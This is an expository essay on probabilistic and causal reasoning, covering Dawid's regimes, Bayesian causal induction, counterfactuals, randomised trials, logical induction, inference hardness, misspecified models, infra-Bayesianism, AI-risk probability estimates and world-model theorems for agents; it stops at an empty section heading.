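Dawid, who had rejected reasoning about a patient's two potential outcomes, developed a decision-theoretic approach without them. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) lists his influence diagrams and decision problems among the formal versions of Pearl's interventions. Dawid's models include a variable for the regime under which the data arise. At the hospital, the regimes are usual practice, treating everyone and treating no one. The regime has no probability because somebody chooses it, so it appears only as a condition, as in "the probability of recovery given that the regime is to treat everyone".

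Causal assumptions then become statements of independence. If the share of severe cases is the same in every regime, and recovery depends on the regime only through severity and treatment, the adjustment formula follows and gives 65%. If instead recovery depends on the regime only through treatment, the answer is 50%. Both assumptions concern observable quantities. For example, the hospital could treat everyone for a month and check whether 40% of severe patients still recover.

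### Learning which way the arrow points

In both methods, someone supplies the causal assumption. A Bayesian can also assign probabilities to competing causal assumptions and update them from data. *Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) works through the simplest case, in which either X causes Y or Y causes X. Each variable is true half the time, and they agree three quarters of the time. If both hypotheses start with probability 1/2, seeing X and Y both true leaves them at 1/2, because each hypothesis gives that observation a probability of 3/8.

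Suppose the reasoner sets X to true and then finds that Y is true. If X causes Y, the probability of this result was 3/4. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability was 1/2. The probability that X causes Y therefore rises to (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2), or 3/5. The same method can distinguish between the two hospital models. If a reasoner thinks them equally likely, and 65 of 100 patients recover after the hospital treats them regardless of severity, the probability of the model in which severity comes first rises to about 99%.

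Ortega represents the problem with a probability tree, an idea he takes from Shafer. The first branching settles which hypothesis is true, and later branchings settle the variables in causal order. A causal graph fixes the direction of each arrow, so representing uncertainty about direction requires a further level above the graph. To intervene on X, one replaces every branching that settles X with one that makes the chosen value certain. Shafer had not defined interventions on his trees, so this operation is an addition to the probabilities, much like the choice of shared parameters. The forum essay *A Bayesian Explanation of Causal Models* reaches a similar position by treating a causal model as a conjunction of causal laws. One law might be that water makes a pavement slippery, however often somebody wets it and mops it dry. A conjunction of laws is a proposition, so a reasoner can give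 it a prior.

### What the actual and the imagined case share

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, extend the joint model to counterfactuals. In their example, a friend took aspirin before an exam, but her headache lasted and hurt her performance. The reasoner wants to know whether a larger dose would have cured it in time. To answer this, the reasoner writes down one distribution for the actual and the imagined case, and decides which unobserved factors have the same value in both. The headache's initial severity does not change. Among the other influences on how long it lasted, her weight and general health would carry over, but chance variation in the active substance would not, since a different dose would have meant different tablets.

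The choice changes the answer for the severe, untreated hospital patient who did not recover. The earlier figure of 14% assumed that everything unmodelled would have stayed the same. If only severity stays the same and the other factors are redrawn at random, the chance that she would have recovered with treatment is 40%, the recovery rate for treated severe patients. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual always keeps every background variable fixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore regard structural causal models as sufficient for counterfactuals but not necessary, and as too restrictive when some of the randomness should be redrawn.

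A trial does not determine which factors to keep. Ibeling and Icard proved that any causal assumption that would generally let a reasoner infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones cannot be verified statistically, even when the order of events is known. The joint model's greater freedom therefore requires the reasoner to justify one more judgement.

### Whether causation reduces to probability

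Philosophers have tried to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample, in which a fall in a barometer's mercury makes a storm more likely without causing it, because low air pressure produces both. The usual remedy is to hold the pressure fixed, after which the barometer reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm. But the definition then has to specify which factors to hold fixed, and severity should be held fixed in one of the two hospital models but not in the other, although their probabilities are the same.

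The order of events distinguishes the two hospital models, but it does not always distinguish causal models. Pearl uses an example that goes back to Otte (1981), in which a switch turns on two lamps, one a split second before the other. The switch may operate both lamps, or it may operate only the earlier one, which then turns on the later one. The probabilities and timing are the same in both arrangements, but if someone disables the earlier lamp, the later one still lights in the first arrangement and stays dark in the second. Pearl reports that philosophers had given up on reducing causation to probability some twenty years before he wrote, and had accepted notions such as "counterfactual" as basic.

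The example depends on lamps that never fail. If the earlier lamp sometimes burned out by itself, the two arrangements would produce different frequencies. Even with perfect lamps, a Bayesian can assign "the later lamp lights if someone disables the earlier one" a probability of 1 under one arrangement and 0 under the other. Pearl could answer that this proposition is already about an intervention, so stating it requires a causal concept.

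In a 2025 talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni presented work with Herrmann, Levinstein and Rushing and claimed that interventional propositions reduce in general to probabilistic ones. The reduction applies within structural causal models, where Bareinboim and colleagues claim to have proved the opposite. Mohseni also announced a representation theorem for causal learning in the style of de Finetti. De Finetti's own theorem concerns someone who thinks that, in an endless sequence of days, the probability of a record of wet and dry ones does not depend on their order. Her forecasts match those she would make if every day had the same unknown chance of rain, so she need not believe in any chance beyond her own opinions.

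A causal counterpart would begin with judgements that certain cases are interchangeable, such as a severely ill patient whose doctor chose the treatment and another who received it on the hospital's orders. In 1981, Lindley and Melvin Novick used such judgements to decide when to break a table down by a third variable. They declined to discuss causation because the concept did not seem well defined. Lattimore and Rohde present their construction as a formal version of Lindley and Novick's idea. Pearl thought it perverse to accept judgements of interchangeability, which few people find easy to make, while distrusting the plain causal story behind them.

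A reduction to such judgements need not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because a reasoner with opinions about how observed and treated cases resemble each other is using more than passive observations. De Finetti's theorem showed that forecasters need not believe in objective chances, but it did not change the rules of forecasting. If the causal version is similar, it will matter more to the metaphysics of causation than to the practice of estimating effects.

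The philosopher David Papineau bases the reduction on facts about the world instead of anyone's beliefs. He asks what causation must be like for techniques that infer causes from correlations to succeed. In his account, laws are causal and run in one direction because the many chance influences on them are probabilistically independent. Both hospital models have independent background variables, so we cannot use this criterion to choose between them from the table. But Papineau's view still implies that there is a fact about which model, if either, is correct, since at most one of the two sets of influences exists in the hospital.

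### Why a Bayesian would toss a coin

Randomised trials are the standard way to learn the effects of interventions, and critics have accused Bayesian theory of being unable to justify them. They argue that the expected value of allocating patients at random is the average of the expected values of the possible allocations. At least one particular allocation is therefore as good as randomising, and an ideal Bayesian could choose it. Jaynes accepted this conclusion and held that anyone willing to think harder could always find a better procedure than a randomised one.

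He had a point about cases where the important factors are recorded. Suppose a trial has ten mild and ten severe patients and treats ten of the twenty. Random assignment puts exactly five severe patients in the treated group only 34% of the time. In about 18% of allocations, one group has at least seven of the ten severe patients. An experimenter who knows each patient's severity should balance the groups deliberately.

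Unrecorded factors cause the trouble. An experimenter who picks patients by eye may favour the sicker ones without noticing. The answer then depends again on the unknown rate q, and no amount of data can correct the prior on it. When a coin decides who is treated, the treated patients are a fair sample of all the patients, so their recovery rate also estimates how the others would have fared with treatment. In the two-system model, the coin also removes the arrow from severity to treatment in the observed half. With enough records, the reasoner can then learn the rate she needs, and her prior loses its influence. Rubin argued in 1978 that a Bayesian analyst can leave the reasons for each patient's treatment out of the model when allocation is random.

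For a Bayesian who is certain that arrival order has nothing to do with severity, treating every other patient works as well as randomising. Few people can be certain of that, and colleagues with other priors may disagree. The argument against randomising therefore holds for a reasoner who trusts every detail of her own prior and has nobody else to persuade. Any other experimenter has good Bayesian reasons to randomise, including doubt about her own model.

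### The verbal part and the practical part

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the disagreement "primarily semantic", and they are mostly right. They trace it to the word "statistical", which Pearl restricted to associations among observed variables and which his critics apply to any probability model. Both sides get 65% and 55% for the hospital, and both need an assumption that the records cannot test. The problems are also no easier for a computer in one notation than in the other. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) shows how to convert the question of whether a set of causal probability statements is consistent into the same question about ordinary probability statements, with only a modest amount of extra computation. The conversion treats each complete description of the results of all interventions as one possibility.

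Cox's foundation has room for causal propositions, but someone who builds a reasoner still has to supply their logic as premises, as with "all men are mortal". A machine that uses Van Horn's function treats "she took the treatment and recovered" and "she would recover if treated" as unrelated symbols. It could give the first a probability of 25% and the second 20% without breaking any rule of probability. To rule this out, the builder has to add the premise that a patient who takes the treatment has the outcome she would have if someone gave it to her, which follows from the composition axiom for counterfactuals. The second probability must then be at least as high as the first.

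An examiner can also use the inequality as a new test of coherence. If a system estimates that 25% of patients take a drug and recover, but that only 20% would recover if everyone took it, its estimates contradict each other, and the examiner can detect this without running a trial.

The builder must also connect the model to things the machine can do. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model's predictions bear on real outcomes only after someone decides which actions correspond to which interventions. An order to treat every patient might overfill the wards and lower the recovery rates that step 4 carried over. The order would then be a different intervention from do(T = 1), although both mean "treat everyone". If the builder counted an action as do(T = 1) only when the results matched the prediction,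 no result could show that the model was wrong.

A reasoner therefore needs to know which probabilities each of its actions leaves unchanged. It can store this knowledge as arrows in a graph, shared parameters or independence from a regime. A program that has only the hospital's records and treats "patients who took the drug" as equivalent to "patients to whom I give the drug" will compare 50% with 70% and withhold a treatment that works, even if its probabilities are coherent and match the records exactly.

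## 1990 to 2026: reasoners with limited computing and incomplete hypotheses

A reasoner with the right causal assumptions still has to work out what follows from them, but the theorems of Cox and Van Horn take no account of that work. Both give logically equivalent statements the same plausibility, so a reasoner who meets their conditions already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Learning from evidence also requires a good list of hypotheses. Real machines lack both logical omniscience and such a list.

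### A digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%, but the rules of probability require a reasoner who is certain of arithmetic to give it a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic implies the claim, and a claim cannot be less probable than something that implies it. If the digit is not a 7, the claim contradicts arithmetic.

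Van Horn's function gives the same result. A computer finds the digit through a long but finite series of "and", "or" and "not" operations, and a premise that lists them all determines the digit.

A reasoner can work out a digit of π by thinking alone, but cannot learn how Borel's tossed coin landed until somebody looks at it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. It also weakens the betting argument for probability, because a bookmaker who has looked up the digit can take money for certain from anyone who will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim about the digit is true.

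One repair is to require that B be at least as probable as A only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking suggested a similar weakening in 1967. But before the proof is found, the relaxed rule allows the reasoner to give the digit a probability of either 99% or 10%, so the reasoner also needs a standard for judging guesses.

### The cost of calculation

Bayesian networks run into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in them is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also quickly solve thousands of other problems, including some in scheduling and circuit design, for which nobody has found a fast method.

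Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard because a network can represent any formula of propositional logic. For the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", the network has a node for each symbol, with probability 1/2 of being true, a node for each bracket, and a final node that is true when both brackets are. The probability that the final node is true is the share of the eight truth assignments that satisfy the formula, here 4/8. A fast way to calculate this probability for every formula would also be a fast way to tell whether a given formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. With 100 symbols there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Van Horn's function is a count of truth assignments, so it is at least as hard to compute.

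In the worst case, the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, although *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network are easier. Holmes's network is one of these, because no two of its variables are connected by more than one path. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding only the most probable combination of values is also hard, even for some restricted kinds of graph.

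When there is no evidence, a program can approximate any one probability by simulating the network 10,000 times, following the arrows. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point, however large the network is. Once the program has evidence, it has to discard every run that conflicts with it. If the evidence occurs in only one run in a million, probably none of the 10,000 runs will remain.

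Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast method can approximate probabilities in every Bayesian network, unless fast methods exist for all problems in NP, including deciding whether a logical formula can be true. To see why, take a formula F with 100 symbols, add a new symbol s, and treat all assignments of true and false as equally likely. Let the evidence be that either s and F are both true, or s is false and all 100 symbols are true. If F can never be true, the probability of s given this evidence is 0. If k assignments make F true, it is k/(k + 1), which is at least 1/2. An estimate guaranteed to be within 20 percentage points would therefore reveal whether F can be true.

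### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the Dutch book argument to get a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. Each day, their reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A slow deductive process also outputs more theorems every day.

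A trader is a rule that looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

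If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, and once a proof made every share worth $1, the profit would grow without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable although neither A nor B is, and A costs 20 cents and B 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5, but after the proof of "A or B" they are worth at least $10 in every assignment of truth values that remains possible. A market that no efficient trader exploits cannot offer such profits indefinitely.

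From this one condition, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of each sentence converges and that the limiting prices obey the rules of probability. The more useful results concern prices before they reach their limits. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Someone can verify the claim for any one input by running the program, but the run may take years. A logical inductor eventually gives each new claim of this kind a price near $1 long before the run would finish. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if the prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can detect, a trader using that method could exploit them.

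The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at a profit, because only about one in ten would pay out.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. One of the remaining five requires confidence in a general law to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances. No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit. Work on such limits continues, for example in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

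The algorithm has two parts. The first lists all efficient traders, gives them budgets and merges them into a single trader, with less weight for those later in the list. The second finds prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whichever unproved sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at every price. But if a trader's orders change continuously, and it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, it must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

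Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and the weights show why. The hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹. The proof therefore caps its gains only at several times 10³⁰ dollars, so a pattern that only this trader can detect may go unlearned for an extremely long time. No program can calculate how long to wait for the price of a theorem to come within a chosen distance of $1 and stay there, because such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible.

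The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If the first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. The theory therefore offers an ideal for reasoners with limited computing time, but an examiner cannot use it to test a system's answers in any given year.

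*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems, applies logical induction to programs that have to predict one another. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When time is limited, FairBot either finds a proof or does not, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search was still going on.

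### When the true hypothesis is missing

The policeman who considered only kinds of thief could never conclude that the man was innocent. Even when the list contains a hypothesis close to the truth, Bayes' rule can fail to settle on the closest one, although people often hope it will. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple case of this failure.

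They generated data by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x evenly between −1 and 1 and made y random noise around 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The correct curve is therefore a flat line at 0. In one version, the candidates were polynomial curves, from the flat line up to degree 50, and every model assumed that the noise has the same spread at every x. That assumption is false, because about half the points have no noise. The flat line was still the closest candidate, and the prior gave it substantial weight. But as data accumulated, probability moved to more and more complex models, which predicted y badly.

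The points at zero caused the problem, although they lie exactly on the correct line. Without them, the standard method did very well. Roughly, many wiggly curves agree near x = 0, where half the data are, and disagree elsewhere. Their average gives narrow predictions at 0 and wide ones everywhere else, which fits the data better than any single model on the list. Bayes' rule raises the probability of these curves because their average fits well, even though each one predicts y poorly.

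Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 ignores the data. They choose the rate by checking how well each setting predicts every observation from the earlier ones, an approach that goes back to Dawid. In the polynomial example this gave a rate of about 0.4, so evidence favouring one hypothesis 20 to 1 counted as only about 3.3 to 1. Their method clearly beat the standard one when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right.

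With a learning rate below 1, the reasoner predicts better but no longer follows Bayes' rule, which is a consequence of Cox's conditions. A defender of Cox can answer that the reasoner should have included models with uneven noise. That would work here, but only for someone who already suspects uneven noise. Grünwald and van Ommen cautioned that further study was needed to show whether real data cause similar failures.

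### Sets of distributions

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, in which a reasoner can work with a whole set of probability distributions, without weighting them, and choose the action whose worst result across the set is best. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty to which the reasoner cannot attach probabilities. The aim is a guarantee that holds even if no hypothesis describes the world completely, as long as the world stays within the limits the set allows.

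Learning from evidence can then make an agent reverse its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and somebody draws one ball. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. A bet on "red or yellow" might win with a probability of only 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. A cautious agent, which compares bets by their worst cases, chooses "black or yellow". Now it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each possible mixture and compares the worst cases again, "black or yellow" might have probability 0, while "red or yellow" has at least 1/3. The agent would then switch to "red or yellow", against the plan it preferred at the start.

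Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each mixture, what a bet would have earned in the cases that the evidence has excluded. With y yellow balls, that amount is y/90 for either bet. Including it makes "black or yellow" worth 60/90 whatever y is, and "red or yellow" worth (30 + y)/90, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. However, its choice now depends on the value of outcomes that it knows did not happen.

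Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. In their main test, it chooses repeatedly between two slot-machine arms. One arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a $1,000 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability for it and always choose the arm that looks best.

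| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, but its caution increases its regret when the world is mostly safe. A median regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

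The Bayesian faces an extreme error in this test. The regrets in the table imply a catastrophe about once in 100 pulls of the trapped arm, so a Bayesian that assigns probability p to the risky world expects 0.7 − 10p from the better arm and 0.3 from the other. Once it knows which arm is which, it avoids the trap if p is above 4%. A moderately cautious prior would have given much the same protection.

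Aryal and colleagues also tested a problem that is hard for agents that treat their own choices as interventions. A transparent box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that treats its choice as independent of earlier causes takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, so it usually gets only $1 when the predictor is good. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, and takes only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. In this test, it already knew all the rewards and the predictor's accuracy.

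So far the agent handles only small problems in which the state does not change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Kosoy published theory on related learning problems in 2025 and 2026, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation agents need to guard against the worst case.

### Priors that the evidence leaves alone

Evidence may fail to correct a reasoner's prior even if the reasoner has unlimited computing and a complete list of hypotheses, as with the unrecorded recovery rate q in the hospital. The 2026 forum essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity have this problem. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid strike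 is canonical because astronomers agree on the mechanics and every new observation bears on the answer.

The essay contrasts two frameworks for thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building highly capable AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI risk, answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. If models built in the two frameworks predict the same history up to today, the likelihood ratio of that history is 1, so it doesn't change a person's probability, whether they start at 90% or 2%. Some evidence may even push people further apart, since one person may see a system that finds many software flaws as a danger and another may see it as a better defence.

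A preference for simple hypotheses does not settle the matter either. A reasoner might halve a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit needed to write it as a computer program. But the program's length depends on the programming language, and a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The length of a program that translates between the languages limits the disagreement, but that program can be long. The essay adds that definitions of the event, such as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, refer to an endless future that no finite observation can confirm.

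One commenter objected that astronomers on a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics learned elsewhere to predict what a Moon-sized one would do. Arguments about AI, the commenter said, likewise rest on claims about algorithms and economics that everyday evidence can test. The essay's author replied that people agree on the physics of meteors but dispute the mechanisms involved in AI.

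The arithmetic about likelihood ratios is right, but it applies only where the rival models make the same predictions. The essay assumes this of the AI models without showing it. As a remedy, it proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable precursor and what it would mean. Suppose both accept that a certain laboratory result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Five independent results like this would multiply the odds by 243, raising a 2% probability of catastrophe to 83% and a 90% probability to over 99.9%. Five equally strong results in the other direction would lower the 90% probability to under 4%.

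Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related distinction between proximate estimates, such as how often a current alignment technique fails, and the ultimate estimate of the probability of extinction. Researchers can check a proximate estimate against outcomes, but getting from there to a 15% chance of extinction takes a series of further judgements. That is a good reason to distrust the figure's precision. People still have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and spending nothing is also a decision made under uncertainty.

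### Whether to approximate the ideal

Joyce's accuracy argument gives only a limited guarantee for a machine that cannot be fully coherent, because some steps towards coherence can make its answers less accurate. The system described earlier gave "every valve of this type is safe" 0.9 and "valve 12 is safe" 0.7. Setting both to 0.8, the nearest coherent pair, lowers the squared penalty whatever the truth is, though if valve 12 is unsafe, the penalty falls only from 1.30 to 1.28. Raising the figure for valve 12 to 0.9 also restores coherence, but if the valve is unsafe, the penalty rises to 1.62.

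Finding the nearest coherent answer itself takes a lot of computation when there are many statements. Claims that each have probability 1 are coherent only if they can all be true together, and deciding whether they can is the same hard problem that Cooper used. A wrong prior can also cause a much larger error than an approximate calculation. In the disease example, a program that approximated the calculation and reported 17% would be close to the exact answer of 15%. A program that used a prior of 1% for a patient from the 20% group would calculate exactly and still be off by 67 percentage points.

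A repair that takes little computation can also hide useful information. A system that gives a proposition 0.75 and its denial 0.30 could divide both by their sum and report 0.71 and 0.29. The new pair is coherent but, if the proposition is true, less accurate than the old one. An examiner who wants to use incoherence as a warning sign needs the original answers.

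## 2024 to 2026: theorems on what a capable agent must have learned

Cox, Van Horn and Pearl gave reasons for building probability or causal models into a reasoner. Many capable systems have neither built in, because engineers train a neural network until it performs well. Since 2024, several researchers have proved that an agent that performs well in enough situations must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design.

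A well-known earlier version of this idea is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is much weaker than the title, because its definition of a model includes a regulator that takes the same action in every state.

### Decisions under changing conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) made the idea more exact. Its agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect the environment variables that matter for the utility. A program that labels X-rays meets this condition, because its label does not change the patient's bones. The best decision must also depend on how likely the states of the environment are, since otherwise the agent could ignore those probabilities.

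Richens and Everitt then change the environment through local interventions, which change a variable without taking any other variable into account. An intervention may fix the variable at one value, shift it by a constant or swap true and false. Interventions can also be mixed, such as a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another. The agent is told which mixture applies but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its regret, here the shortfall in expected utility, must stay below a bound δ after every such change.

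An observer who knows the utility function and an optimal agent's decisions under all these mixtures can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never sees. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ. The theorem covers almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of some quantity but never the expected utility of a decision.

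### Two diseases and a painkiller

In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor cannot observe whether a patient has disease X or disease Y, and decides only whether to give pain relief. Suppose relief has a net benefit of −2 for a patient with neither disease, 1 with X alone, 2 with Y alone and 3 with both. Withholding it has a benefit of 0. Half the patients have X. Because X causes Y, 50% of patients with X also have Y, compared with 25% of those without X. An observer knows the benefits but not these frequencies.

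If a treatment cures everyone of X, 25% of patients have Y, and the average benefit of relief is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1. An optimal doctor withholds relief, so the observer learns only that the average is negative. To find its value, the observer mixes this change with one that gives everybody both diseases, where relief has a benefit of 3. If q is the chance of the first change, the average benefit is −q + 3(1 − q), and the doctor stops giving relief when q passes 0.75. From that switch, the observer can infer that the unknown benefit b satisfies 0.75b + 0.25 × 3 = 0, so b is −1 and the frequency of Y must be 25%.

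The same method gives the other frequencies:

| Change | Average benefit of relief | Mixed with | Doctor switches at q = | Frequency recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | −1 | both diseases (3) | 0.75 | Y: 25% |
| Everybody has X | 2 | neither disease (−2) | 0.50 | Y: 50% |
| Nobody has Y | −0.5 | both diseases (3) | 0.86 | X: 50% |
| Everybody has Y | 2.5 | neither disease (−2) | 0.44 | X: 50% |

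Changing X alters the frequency of Y, but changing Y does not affect X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. Together these numbers determine the whole distribution. For larger problems, Richens and Everitt work backwards from the utility and recover one variable at a time while holding others fixed.

A doctor whose model reversed the arrow between X and Y would fail. It could match the patient records perfectly, with Y in 37.5% of patients and X more common among them. But she would expect a cure for X to leave Y at 37.5%, so she would estimate the average benefit of relief as −0.5 and switch at q = 0.86. At q = 0.8 she would give relief, leaving her patients 0.2 worse off on average than if she had withheld it.

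If the observer knows only that the doctor's regret never exceeds 0.2, the switch in the first row can come anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, so the estimated frequency of Y can be anywhere between 18% and 31%. With errors this large, an observer cannot distinguish a weak cause from no cause. Richens and Everitt's method omits the arrow in such cases, so it can miss a weak cause but does not add false ones.

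Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right arrow about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents by calculating the best decision and choosing at random whenever the worse one stayed within the bound. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates imperfect decisions, but not what a trained network learns.

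### Where the causal knowledge has to come from

The causal hierarchy theorem showed that observational data almost never determine the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with this, because an agent's best decisions under changed conditions already contain information about interventions. If those decisions determine the causal model, a training method can produce them only if its training data and built-in assumptions also determine the model.

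The hospital's records fit two causal models. Treating everyone raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in one model and lowers it by 20 in the other. A program trained only on the records has to act the same way in both. If it treats a random third of the patients, it falls about 6.7 percentage points short of the best possible recovery rate in each model, and any other share does worse in one of them. The theorem does not cover this case, because the treatment affects recovery, but Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to such decisions. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can calculate good decisions after any intervention and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

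### Goals in sequence

Most agents act many times, and their actions change what happens next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents in an environment with finitely many states. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of these transition probabilities.

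The agent receives goals, which can have several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.5, an agent must succeed at least 30% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

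Suppose a robot's push opens a swing door with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find that number by watching the robot's choices. The observer asks the robot either to turn left first and then have at most k of ten pushes open the door, or to turn right first and then have more than k open it. The robot must return to the same spot between pushes. For k = 6, turning right succeeds with probability 65% and turning left with 35%. For k = 7, turning left succeeds with probability 62%. An optimal robot therefore turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards.

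The observer subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer needs only the robot's first turn for each k and never has to watch the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

Less capable robots reveal the probability too. If δ = 0.5, the switch for 100 pushes can come anywhere from 68 to 72. In general, for a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

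|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push takes two steps and the first turn adds one. For the door, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| 201 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 2,001 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Making a goal 100 times longer cuts the bound to about a tenth. So even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate probabilities if that rate is no higher on long enough goals. When δ is small and goals are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

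The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If one push in 200 sets off an alarm, the chance of no alarm in 100 pushes is about 61%. An optimal robot would bet on "at most 0 alarms", so the observer would estimate the probability of an alarm as zero. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon or a nonzero failure rate need not learn some unlikely transitions, which may include the ones an engineer most wants to know about.

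### The test and the exception

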